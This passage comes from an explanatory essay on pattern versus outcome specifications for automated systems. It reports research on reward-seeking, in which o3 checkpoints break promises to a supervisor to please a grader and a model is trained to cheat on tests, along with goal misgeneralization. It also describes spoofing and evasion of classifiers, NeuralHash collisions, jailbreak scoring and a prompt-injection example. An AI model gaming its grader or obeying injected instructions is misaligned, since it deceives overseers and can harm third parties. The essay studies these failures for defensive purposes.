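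The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooler. The existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat trained systems in the same way. A policy frozen after training generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do. But the training process would have produced a different policy if the change had been present during training, so the training process counts as the agent.

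### The two warehouse systems under test

Suppose the owner starts to store a metal that burns more fiercely when wet. A fire now costs $3,000,000 if the sprinklers open, up from $200,000, and still costs $2,000,000 if it is left unchecked. The change appears in the inventory, and both systems otherwise stay as they were.

The pattern version opens the sprinklers at the same smoke density as before, so it fails the test. It would also fail if the effect of the water changed in any other way. The outcome version compares 2,000,000 × *p* for leaving the sprinklers shut with 36,000 + 3,000,000 × *p* for opening them. Opening is now worse at every value of *p*, so the outcome version keeps them shut and closes the fire doors or calls a guard instead. It passes as long as it receives the inventory and its model represents what water does to burning metal. If either is missing, it opens the sprinklers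 as the pattern version does.

The pattern version also passes if the designer is counted as part of it. The designer based the 2% threshold on the expected damage, and would have chosen something else for a building full of this metal. Both arrangements therefore include a step that adapts to consequences, though in the pattern version that step ended at installation.

Some systems are in between. The owner could have a program recalculate the smoke threshold from the inventory each evening. The controller would follow a fixed rule during the night, but the next evening's calculation would take the metal into account and stop the sprinklers from opening. The program could change only the threshold, so it could not choose to close the fire doors instead. A frozen network trained to keep damage low could also adjust to changes in the inventory, if the inventory was among its inputs and its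 training was varied enough. It might fail with a metal unlike anything in its training data.

Even imperfect adaptation can be informative. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model solely from how a system's decisions change under many different interventions. For example, a doctor might choose different treatments after a disease has been cured in the population. In simulations, the researchers let agents choose the worse of two decisions as long as the loss stayed within a set limit. Even with fairly loose limits, the reconstruction identified what caused what with high accuracy.

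Whether the two forms can be told apart depends on whether one is comparing instructions or running systems. As instructions, they differ in kind. "Open the sprinklers above this smoke density" specifies only an action, while "keep fire damage low" specifies only a result, and neither *U*_π nor the list of good histories changes that. Running systems differ in degree, according to the range of changes in their actions' effects to which they would adapt. The smoke-threshold controller, taken without its designer, would adapt to none. The nightly recalculation would adapt to some, and the full outcome version to more, within the limits of its model and information.

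## How each form carries over to new situations

A trained system can learn to respond to something that only accompanied what its designer specified, as with the fire policy that protected only the loading bay. The learned behaviour may even take the other form, as when a designer specifies an outcome and gets a system that reacts to a pattern.

This table sorts failures under distribution shift by what the designer specified and what the trained system came to respond to:

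| | System responds to a pattern | System responds to an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer specified a pattern** | An X-ray classifier recognises the hospital instead of the disease | Evidence is thin: a language model shown ten sample dialogues asks a pointless question before answering |
| **Designer specified an outcome** | A game agent rewarded for collecting a coin runs to the right and ignores the coin | A language model rewarded for good work does what it believes its grader rewards |

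Only the last case has a test like the one for the mouse on ice, in which researchers change what an action achieves and see whether the system adapts. For the other cases, the choice of column is a judgement about which description fits better.

### A pattern learned as a different pattern

In *shortcut learning*, a system gets the right answers in training by using a feature that happens to accompany the intended one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions the well-known example of a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

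A classifier can appear to detect pneumonia when it only recognises which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose 90% of one hospital's X-rays show pneumonia and 1% of another's do. A classifier that labels every X-ray from the first hospital as pneumonia and every X-ray from the second as pneumonia-free is right on 94.5% of an equal mix of the two. If a third hospital's images resemble the first's but only 1% of its patients have pneumonia, the same classifier is right 1% of the time there. Testing it on more images from the original two hospitals would not have revealed the problem.

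Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model that depends on an irrelevant feature and measured the effect. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each multiple-choice question. The label has no bearing on which answer is right. Rewarding the right answer amounts to a pattern specification, because each question has one correct letter whatever happens afterwards.

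The researchers first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on transcripts of two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. The model learned to answer as each of them about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on questions with label A only, after which the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 0.40 to zero. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

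The model had not lost the knowledge it needed, since the questions were the same. Its final accuracy under label A was also close to the 65% that the original Gemma model scored before any of this training. Reinforcement learning had mostly selected one of two behaviours that were already there. In the researchers' idealised version, the model follows policy *i* with weight *w*ᵢ, and that policy earns an average reward *r*ᵢ on the training tasks. Training raises the total

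*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

The weight of every policy that earns less than the best one provably shrinks towards zero. Bob earns nothing by refusing under label A, so Bob's weight shrinks towards zero. The calculation does not depend on what Alice does under label B.

The construction is artificial because Barzdukas and colleagues planted both characters themselves, and they don't expect natural failures to resemble it closely. The result shows that a model can succeed in training and still fail completely on the same task elsewhere, but not that this is common. Another version used years as labels. Training on questions marked 2025 improved the model on those but left it underperforming on 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 still didn't help with 2027. A developer who retrained a model like this on each new year's tasks would still see it underperform on the following year's.

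### A pattern learned as an outcome

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about simple sums such as *j* + *o* − 6. In each, the computer asks the user for the two unknown values and then gives the answer. The model handled sums with one or three unknowns well. But when the user asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user had answered, even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known.

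The designers specified a pattern by supplying examples to imitate. Shah and colleagues describe the model as having learned a goal, to query the user at least once before answering. But the rule "open with a question" would produce the same dialogue. A test could separate the two by having the user volunteer a value before the model asks for anything. A model with the goal of hearing from the user could then answer at once, whereas one following the rule would still ask. The dialogues with no unknowns don't distinguish between these explanations, so they are weak evidence that a system can turn a specified pattern into an outcome of its own.

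### An outcome learned as a pattern

In the standard example of goal misgeneralization, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game. They rewarded it for collecting a coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. Højmark and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to run right, not to seek the coin. The reward was correct, but in training, running right had brought just as much reward. Reaching the end of the level could also be called an outcome, but the agent can run right without locating any particular thing.

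*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) isolates this effect in a very small model. Training rewarded only the quality of an action, but the researchers made another trait correlate with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If none of the available actions showed the trait, training couldn't change how common it was. Running right spread in the same way, because it was correlated with success.

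Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which accompanying features an agent learns to rely on. They trained agents in randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes, each containing an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent saw the maze as an image. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

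Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 objects, which came in three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy on a second object, so their main analysis covers 12 + 96 = 108 agents. No agent had to choose between objects during training, but each test maze contained two, drawn from a set of 24 that included a new colour and two new shapes. Every agent played 100 times in each of the 276 test environments, one for each possible pair.

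The agents could have wandered at random in such mazes, but their choices were largely consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would prefer object A to object B with probability

σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73% of pairs. This figure measures how well an agent's choices predict its other choices. Predicting them from the agent's training is a separate problem.

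Shape generally mattered more than colour, so an agent trained on a red cross tended to pursue other crosses more than other red things. Nothing in the reward favoured shape, but the preference fits earlier findings about the kind of image-processing network the agents used. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even when the second object shared no features with the first.

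Brown and Young explain both results with a model in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises its features' values until the total reaches a target, and some features learn faster than others. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers, in which the target is 1 and shape learns three times as fast as colour:

- Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 0.75 and "red" 0.25. The agent now prefers a black cross, worth 0.75, to a red ring, worth 0.25.
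- A second stage on a black cross starts at 0.75, so only 0.25 remains to be learned. "Cross" gains about 0.19 of this and "black" about 0.06. Without the first stage, "black" would have reached 0.25.
- "Red" keeps its 0.25, because no red object appears in the second stage. A red cross is now worth about 1.19 and a black cross 1, so the agent prefers its old goal to its new one.

Brown and Young fitted the full model's 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

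These results come from one type of network and one training method in simple mazes, with a single training run for each combination of objects. Developers also train language models in several stages, but these experiments can't show that the same features or the same arithmetic would matter for those models. They do show that knowing the final reward may not be enough to identify an agent's goal. In the warehouse, a fire policy trained first on paper fires and then on electrical ones might still prefer the aisles where the paper was.

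### An outcome learned as another outcome

Højmark and colleagues point out that a language model that pursues its grader's judgement behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended objective, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They call pursuing the grader's judgement *reward-seeking* and measure it by making the two objectives diverge.

The researchers further train two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents say that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other's say the reverse. Both copies then face a programming task that they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If a copy's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, the two copies should act differently. The test is like changing the ice under the mouse, except that only the model's belief about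 the consequences changes.

The researchers put these beliefs in training documents instead of the prompt for two reasons. The beliefs were false and often implausible, so a model might not have accepted them in a prompt. A capable model might also have recognised a stated preference as a test and acted accordingly.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

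| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On programming tasks that differed only in style, such as which of two kinds of loop to use, the model also chose the grader's preferred option more as training went on, averaged across 14 evaluations. The results changed comparatively little when the documents contrasted what users and developers wanted and left out the grader, so the later model had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

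The individual rates are harder to interpret than the differences. In the earlier version, both sets of documents cut promise-breaking substantially, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The trend also varied between programming evaluations. The versions were unfinished and had no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Learning to exploit flawed tests therefore also seems to affect a model's behaviour in situations that involve only a grader's preference.

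### Why varied training may favour the grader

Training in more varied situations is the obvious remedy for the coin-ignoring agent, since a designer can move the coin. But it may make reward-seeking worse because of how behaviours spread during reinforcement learning.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for a common training method in which the model makes several attempts at each task and learns from how their rewards compare. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, and Ā is its average advantage in reward over the other attempts, then each batch of training changes the behaviour's weight, on a logarithmic scale, by

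κη × π × Ā,

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. (Here π is a fraction and not a policy.) A behaviour spreads quickly if it is already common and earns more than the alternatives. The Beam developers found that these two quantities together predicted changes during reinforcement learning better than the behaviour's initial frequency alone.

The variety of training tasks affects π, how often a behaviour appears across all attempts. Suppose a special trick works on only one kind of task and appears in 10% of attempts there, while guessing what the grader wants appears in 1% of attempts at every kind of task, and both have the same advantage. If training covers only the trick's kind of task, it reinforces the trick ten times as strongly as grader-guessing. If the same amount of training is spread over 100 kinds, the trick appears in only 0.1% of all attempts, and training reinforces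 grader-guessing ten times as strongly as the trick. Training reinforces both equally at ten kinds of task, or at 100 kinds if grader-guessing appears in only 0.1% of attempts.

*Physics of RL* makes this argument with its own toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts very rare. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, partly so that researchers can test such arguments.

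In the toy argument, reward-seeking gains from variety because it works across environments. Doing what the user wants also works across environments, so variety favours both strategies over tricks that work in only a few, but it doesn't favour one of the two over the other. If the grader is right about every task, neither has an advantage. Where the grader is wrong, a model that follows it earns more reward than one that does what the user wants. The argument about variety is therefore most worrying for developers whose graders make mistakes, and the models that gamed their tests in programming tasks show that such mistakes are common enough to find.

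### Limited failures and competent ones

People sometimes defend pattern systems by arguing that they fail in limited ways, while a system that pursues a goal fails competently and does more damage. The case of the agent that followed its partner bot supports this. When the bot took a wrong route, the agent collected large penalties, whereas Shah and colleagues note that doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent's skill at avoiding obstacles made its score worse. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) relays a related warning that making a system more capable in new situations without correcting its goal could worsen the results.

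Goal-seekers can also cause the distribution shift themselves. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent changed its own environment by getting better at its task. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer there were. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually destroyed the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping. In a version where trees could not grow back once the forest was empty, the agent still cut down the last one and could never recover.

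Other goal-seekers fail mildly. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. In training, each game lasted 25 steps and monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It still collected some apples but missed others as a result, so its behaviour lay between the intended goal and the wrong one. Gopher's question about the number 6 was also a mild failure, since it delayed the user by only a few seconds.

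Current models do not always pursue a wrong goal consistently. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes their attempts to score well by unintended means as "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly resembling the pursuit of a goal.

Pattern systems can fail without any obvious limit. The model that answered as Alice got every question under label B wrong. A pattern does limit which actions a system can take. A sprinkler controller with a bad classifier cannot postpone an inspection or falsify an inventory, but it can keep the sprinklers off during every fire outside the loading bay. If a company installs the same classifier in 300 warehouses, all 300 have the same blind spot. A system doesn't need a goal to do harm, and the amount of harm depends on the action attached to the pattern. A faulty spam filter loses some messages, while a mine with the wrong target profile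 kills people.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give a better reason to worry more about some failures than others. They distinguish *mistakes*, in which an AI system doesn't know that its actions will cause harm, from *misalignment*, in which it knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Their example of a mistake is an agent that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They argue that ordinary engineering practices such as testing can greatly reduce mistakes, because no adversary is working against the tests.

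A shortcut classifier doesn't adjust its behaviour to pass a test, which gives some support to the defence of pattern systems. But testing finds a shortcut only if someone includes a case where the shortcut fails, such as an X-ray from a third hospital or a fire outside the loading bay. A reward-seeking model may also pass because it has recognised the test and worked out what the examiner rewards, and the developer then learns little from adding cases of the same kind.

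### Training on the cases that separate two goals

If a wrong goal survives because training seldom separates it from the right one, the designer can look for situations that do. Shah and colleagues fixed the shield-collecting agent just by lengthening its training games from 25 steps to 100, so that it sometimes played without monsters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that in CoinRun it was enough to separate the coin from the end of the level in 2% of training levels. Both fixes are easy if the designer already knows what the wrong goal is.

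Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require this knowledge. It uses *regret*, the difference between the best return possible in a situation and the return the system gets:

regret = best possible return − actual return.

Ordinary training raises the average return over a fixed mix of situations. The proposed method, *minimax regret*, adds an adversary that keeps choosing the situations where the system's regret is highest, and the system trains on those.

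In the warehouse, leaving the sprinklers shut during a fire costs an extra $1,764,000. If 1 in 100 simulated fires starts outside the loading bay, a policy that protects only the bay loses an average of $17,640 per fire. An owner might stop training before removing such a small loss. An adversary would fill the simulation with fires outside the bay, where the policy loses the full $1,764,000 each time.

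The researchers prove a general version of this. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, let α be the share of training situations that separate the two goals, and let training stop once the average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, ordinary training can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly. But a policy that comes within ε of the best result against the adversary also comes within ε of the best average return for any mix of the same situations, including mixes that never appeared in training.

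Experiments tested the idea with a simulated mouse in three sets of mazes. In the first, the cheese nearly always lay in the top left corner during training, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" usually earned the same reward. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests, and most training levels had few keys and many chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test levels were ones where the goals called for different behaviour, such as levels with many keys and few chests.

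Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of levels separated the two goals. In the dish mazes, 1% was enough. Every version of the regret method succeeded in the corner mazes at 1%. The most advanced version altered existing levels to make similar ones and calculated the best possible return exactly. It succeeded in all three sets of mazes even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the goals.

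The best possible return can be calculated exactly for a small maze but rarely for anything else. The method sometimes failed when it had to estimate that return from the best result so far. With this estimate, the version that altered levels did worse than ordinary training in the key mazes. The mouse seldom scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate for those levels was too low and the regret looked small. The method also could not help when no training level separated the goals, unless its alterations could create one.

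The proof also assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare situations the adversary finds. This held in the mazes, where the reward was always for the cheese or the chests. A language model's grader may be unreliable there, and the adversary will then train the system on the grader's errors. The method also cannot detect reward-seeking. A model that always does what its grader rewards has no regret by that grader's measure in any situation, so regret cannot guide the adversary's choice of situations.

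## How each form can be deceived

Minimax-regret training uses an adversary that picks the situations where a system does worst. Once the system is in use, people may pick such situations for their own gain. A thief might want the warehouse sprinklers to open so that everyone leaves the building, and an arsonist might want them to stay shut.

*Spoofing* means making a system act by showing it the pattern, or evidence of a state, without the real thing. *Evasion* means keeping a system from acting by hiding the pattern while the real thing is present. Against the smoke-threshold controller, the thief could use theatrical smoke and the arsonist could cover the sensor. Neither needs to know why the owner installed the controller. The thief needs an input that is in the match set but not in the intended set, and the arsonist needs the reverse. Such inputs also occur by accident, but a deceiver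 supplies them on purpose, so the error rate in ordinary use does not reliably predict performance under attack.

### Decoys and stripes

Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) describes an attempt at spoofing in which Russian forces began placing imitation air-defence crews along roads in occupied Ukraine in November 2026. They hope to distract Ukrainian drones that have machine vision, according to UNN's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ, щоб обдурити українські дрони* (2026). Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) points out that a system that mistakes a mannequin for a soldier wastes ammunition on it. Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) reports that China is also supplying Russia with more and more inflatable models of military equipment to lure drones.

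The mannequins show that Russian forces expect the drones to make mistakes, which is weaker evidence than a record of drones making them. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that armies should now aim deception at the whole automated chain of sensing and classification, as well as at the enemy commander. Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys. He says the effect on automated classifiers is his proposal, not something he has observed. He expects that a new decoy might work for only a short time, until engineers train the enemy's system on confirmed examples of it.

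Decoys in the air have a longer record. Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed foam or wooden drones into its attacks. Each carries a lens that reflects radar so strongly that defenders treat the drone as an armed Shahed. Maurin cites media reports that such decoys made up half of the drones launched, and puts their price below $10,000. A Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars, so a defender who fires one worth $500,000 spends at least 50 times what the decoy cost. Ukraine also has a $2,500 interceptor drone, which costs less than the decoy if the decoy's price is close to $10,000. Using it makes each mistake much cheaper, although the defender is no better at recognising decoys.

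Russia has also tried evasion. In *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple describes military vehicles painted in vivid stripes that resemble the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships. The stripes are easy for a person to see, but Todd Humphreys, quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), says the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", so that they no longer look like the images in the classifier's training data. Painting the vehicles this way deliberately creates a distribution shift. Humphreys expects any one paint job to work only briefly, because engineers can retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. The army can then choose another pattern.

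The paint may be less effective against a drone that also senses heat. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the paint's effect depends partly on how the drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint or another covering also hides the truck's heat.

### When a disguise is worth its cost

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, analyse these contests as a game between two players. The "Jury" publishes a classifier *f*, which answers +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". The "Contestant" has features *x* and may change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). The Contestant's payoff is

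*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Going from rejection to acceptance raises *f* from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. The Contestant therefore changes features only if the cost is below 2. The Jury scores a point when its verdict on the changed features matches the correct verdict on the original ones.

One example is a school that notices that children do better if their parents own many books. Parents who learn this can fill an attic with unread books before applying.

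Suppose a place at the school is worth $2,000 to every family and a book costs $10. The school wants to admit children from homes that had more than 250 books to begin with. If it publishes a cut-off of 250, a family with *x* books can reach it by spending $10 × (250 − *x*). This is less than $2,000 whenever *x* is above 50, so a family with 51 books buys 199 more and gets in.

The school could instead publish a cut-off of 450. Reaching it costs 10 × (450 − *x*) dollars, which is below $2,000 only if *x* is above 250. The school would then admit exactly the children it wanted. Hardt and colleagues' method also sets a stricter threshold to allow for the most that anyone would pay to cross it. Anthropic's safety margin has a similar effect, since a slightly disguised request may get past the classifier and still probably be harmless.

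The stricter rule makes some honest families spend money to prove what was already true. A family that already owned 300 books must buy another 150, for $1,500. The rule also depends on the school knowing how much families value a place. A family with no books that valued a place at $5,000 would be willing to spend $4,500 on 450 books.

If families can change a feature at no cost, the school can't rely on it at all. Children who name mathematics as their favourite subject may do well, but once the school publishes a rule that rewards this answer, every applicant can give it. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, the Jury loses nothing by ignoring such differences and using only a threshold on how costly the features are to acquire.

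A pattern therefore resists spoofing to the extent that its features are hard to produce without the real thing. It also helps if they are easy to produce with the real thing, because otherwise the rule will turn honest people away. In the warehouse, smoke alone is easy to fake, since theatrical smoke costs a few dollars. A pattern that also requires intense heat under the ceiling is harder to fake, because producing that much heat and smoke together comes close to lighting a fire.

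Evasion likewise depends on whether someone can hide a feature without losing what makes the thing useful to them. Hardt and colleagues mention a spam message with a link to malware. Removing the link gets the message past the filter but defeats the spammer's purpose. Painting stripes on a truck, however, doesn't reduce how much cargo it can carry.

A feature can be easy to fake even when hiding it has drawbacks. The Harpy homes in on radar emissions, and an air-defence crew that switches off its radar to escape can no longer see approaching aircraft. But a simple transmitter that imitates the radar signal might cost far less than the weapon it attracts.

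Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost estimates were somewhat wrong. But if costs can take any form, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, even finding a rule that no small change would improve is intractable in general.

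Keeping the rule secret is a common alternative. Hardt and colleagues consider it unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the verdicts.

The same weighing of gain against difficulty applies to attacks on AI safeguards. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to *jailbreaks*, techniques for bypassing its safeguards, but that its classifiers make successful ones hard to produce. It has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria. The attacker's gain depends on how far the jailbreak goes beyond existing tools and how many harmful tasks it works for. The difficulty depends on how much skill and effort an attack takes and how hard the technique is to find.

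An attacker can easily reword a request, so its wording is a weak feature to rely on. The model's answer is a better one, because an answer without the harmful content is useless to the attacker. Anthropic's classifiers check both the request and the answer.

### Setting off a trigger against someone else

In the school example, the system judges the same person who changes the features. A deceiver can also direct a system's action at a third party, as the thief does by soaking the owner's stock. Apple's plan to detect child sexual abuse images, announced in August 2021, showed how anyone with a phone could become the target of such a deception.

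The plan relied on a *perceptual hash*, a short string of bits that should be the same for two copies of a picture even if one has been resized or compressed. In Apple's version, NeuralHash, a neural network reduced each photo to 128 numbers, and the software then turned these into 96 bits by applying 96 fixed yes-or-no tests to them. A photo matched if its bits equalled those of a known abuse image in a database.

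Apple allowed for accidental matches. According to Apple (2021), a test on 100 million innocent photos produced three false matches. The company assumed a rate more than thirty times higher, one in a million, and planned to examine an account only after about 30 matches. With these figures, it calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion. Human reviewers would also check the matching photos before Apple reported anyone.

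The calculation works for accidental false matches because each one is unlikely, so 30 almost never happen to the same person. It doesn't apply to someone who can produce false matches at will, since that person needs only 30 pictures.

Within weeks, outsiders had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced a *collision*, two different images with the same hash. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, then measured how easy this was. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog photos as a stand-in for the database and tried to alter 10,000 unrelated pictures so that each had the same hash as one of the dog photos. They succeeded with 90.81% of them. Some of the altered pictures had visible patches of colour, but in many the change was hard to notice.

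Evasion was even easier. Three kinds of small alteration changed the hash in 98% to 100% of cases, and the one that altered the fewest pixels changed about 21 per picture on average. These rates count any change to the 96-bit hash as a success, but the strongest method also succeeded every time when the researchers required it to change half the bits.

Struppek and colleagues consider forced matches more dangerous than evasion, which only makes the system useless. An attacker could send altered pictures to an innocent person, and the system would flag that person's account without their knowing why. A government that controlled the database could circulate altered protest pictures and see whose devices they ended up on. An attacker would need some of the real database's hashes to target it. Apple distributed these only in encrypted form, though a government might have them.

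Apple replied that the extracted version was generic and that a second, private algorithm would check matches on its servers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). The blog Educated Guesswork quotes Apple's explanation that it chose this independent hash to reject pictures altered to cause false matches. The software company Roboflow tested a similar second check on a published collision by running both images through CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. CLIP associated the real photo with words about dogs and the artificial image with words such as "generated". Roboflow argues that fooling both systems with one image would be much harder than fooling NeuralHash alone.

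Human review should also help here, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends it against collisions. A reviewer can see at once that an altered protest picture shows a protest, because the alteration misleads only the hash. Review could not protect the father whose photos of his son Google reported, because the reviewer saw the same misleading picture as the classifier. Struppek and colleagues also warn that attackers could overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

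Apple withdrew the plan after criticism of its privacy and security, but NeuralHash is still on its devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found that NeuralHash gives different faces the same hash far sooner than it should. An ideal 96-bit hash should need about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) computations to produce such a collision. Using only pictures of faces, they found several after about 2¹⁶ (65,536), without needing to know how NeuralHash works. These collisions are between two faces, not between a face and an image in the database, so they don't give a rate of false accusations. They do suggest that a rate measured on a broad mixture of photos may be too low for an album full of relatives.

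### The emblem on the ambulance

Moyes objects to weapons that spare marked ambulances partly because of the risk of deception. In the Article 36 paper, he warns that if people learn that the markings automatically prevent a strike, such weapons could endanger the status of emblems such as the red cross and red crescent.

The game between Jury and Contestant explains why. Suppose an army would lose a $50,000 truck to such a weapon one time in ten. An emblem that reliably stops the weapon is then worth $5,000 per trip, while the paint might cost $20. The law of armed conflict forbids this misuse, but the risk of prosecution does little to deter an army that expects to escape punishment. If many trucks carry the emblem, the attacker has a reason to remove the exception from its weapons. Real ambulances then lose their protection from those weapons, and also from human gunners who no longer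 trust the emblem.

Moyes argues that by reversing the legal presumption of civilian status, the exception also shifts the burden of proof onto civilians and takes responsibility away from the commander. Like the family with 300 books, civilians must then provide extra evidence of something that was already true. A family that can't afford the extra books loses a school place, but a driver who can't get a marking may be killed.

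The temptation to misuse the emblem already exists, because human gunners also spare ambulances. But a gunner who notices soldiers unloading ammunition from an ambulance can change their mind. A weapon that checks only for the emblem will spare the ambulance every time, so an enemy can rely on it.

### False evidence, false grades and planted goals

A system that pursues an outcome can also act on false evidence. The outcome version of the warehouse system reads the inventory to predict what water will do. Suppose the arsonist adds a false entry for the metal that burns more fiercely when wet. The system now predicts that a fire will cost $3,036,000 if it opens the sprinklers and $2,000,000 if it doesn't, so it keeps them shut. Opening them would have limited the loss to $236,000. The false entry can therefore cost the owner up to $1,764,000, even though the smoke sensor works perfectly and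 the system's reasoning is sound.

This deception has no effect on the pattern version, which doesn't use the inventory. But it requires more knowledge than covering a sensor, for which the arsonist only needs to know the pattern. To choose a useful lie, the arsonist needs some idea of the system's goal and how it predicts the results of its actions.

A deceiver can also corrupt the grader. Systems can fool their graders without help, as the robot hand in front of the camera did, but here an outsider falsifies the grades. If a bribed inspector records no damage in one aisle for a year, a system trained on those records may learn that fires there don't matter. It may go on neglecting the aisle long after the inspector has left, because false grades change what it learns, whereas false evidence misleads it only while the evidence lasts.

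*Prompt injection* is a way for an attacker to give an AI agent a new goal. Agents based on language models read emails, web pages and files. Their instructions are also text, and the model has no completely reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from sentences in a document. Someone who controls a document can therefore insert an instruction that the agent may carry out. For example, if the warehouse agent reads delivery notes, a supplier could use one to instruct it to shut off the water to one of the loading bays.

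Giving the agent an unauthorised instruction differs from lying to it about the world. The agent can check a claim that there is no fire in bay four by going to look, but an instruction to shut off the water is neither true nor false, so checking the facts doesn't settle whether to obey it. The agent has to establish who wrote the instruction and whether that person may give such orders. If it wrongly accepts the instruction, it will use its planning skill for the attacker.

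Injected text is also very cheap, so even a low success rate may not deter attackers. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 200 attempts and earns the attacker $10,000 when it does. Each attempt is then worth $50 on average, so it is worth making if it costs less than that. A defence that cuts the success rate to one in 2,000 lowers that value to $5, which is still more than it costs to send an email.

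### Whether cross-checking helps

Supporters of outcome specifications can reply that an agent with a model of its purpose has a way to catch deceptions. If the smoke sensor reports a fire, the agent can look at the cameras, check the temperature and send the guard, whereas the smoke-threshold controller just opens the sprinklers.

The original warehouse figures show how much such a check could be worth. If the smoke reading implies a 10% chance of fire, opening the sprinklers at once has an expected cost of $56,000. Suppose the guard can find out immediately and with certainty, for $200, whether there is a fire. The system then opens the sprinklers only for a real fire, so the thief's fake smoke no longer leads to water damage. The expected cost falls to 0.1 × $236,000 + $200, or $23,800.

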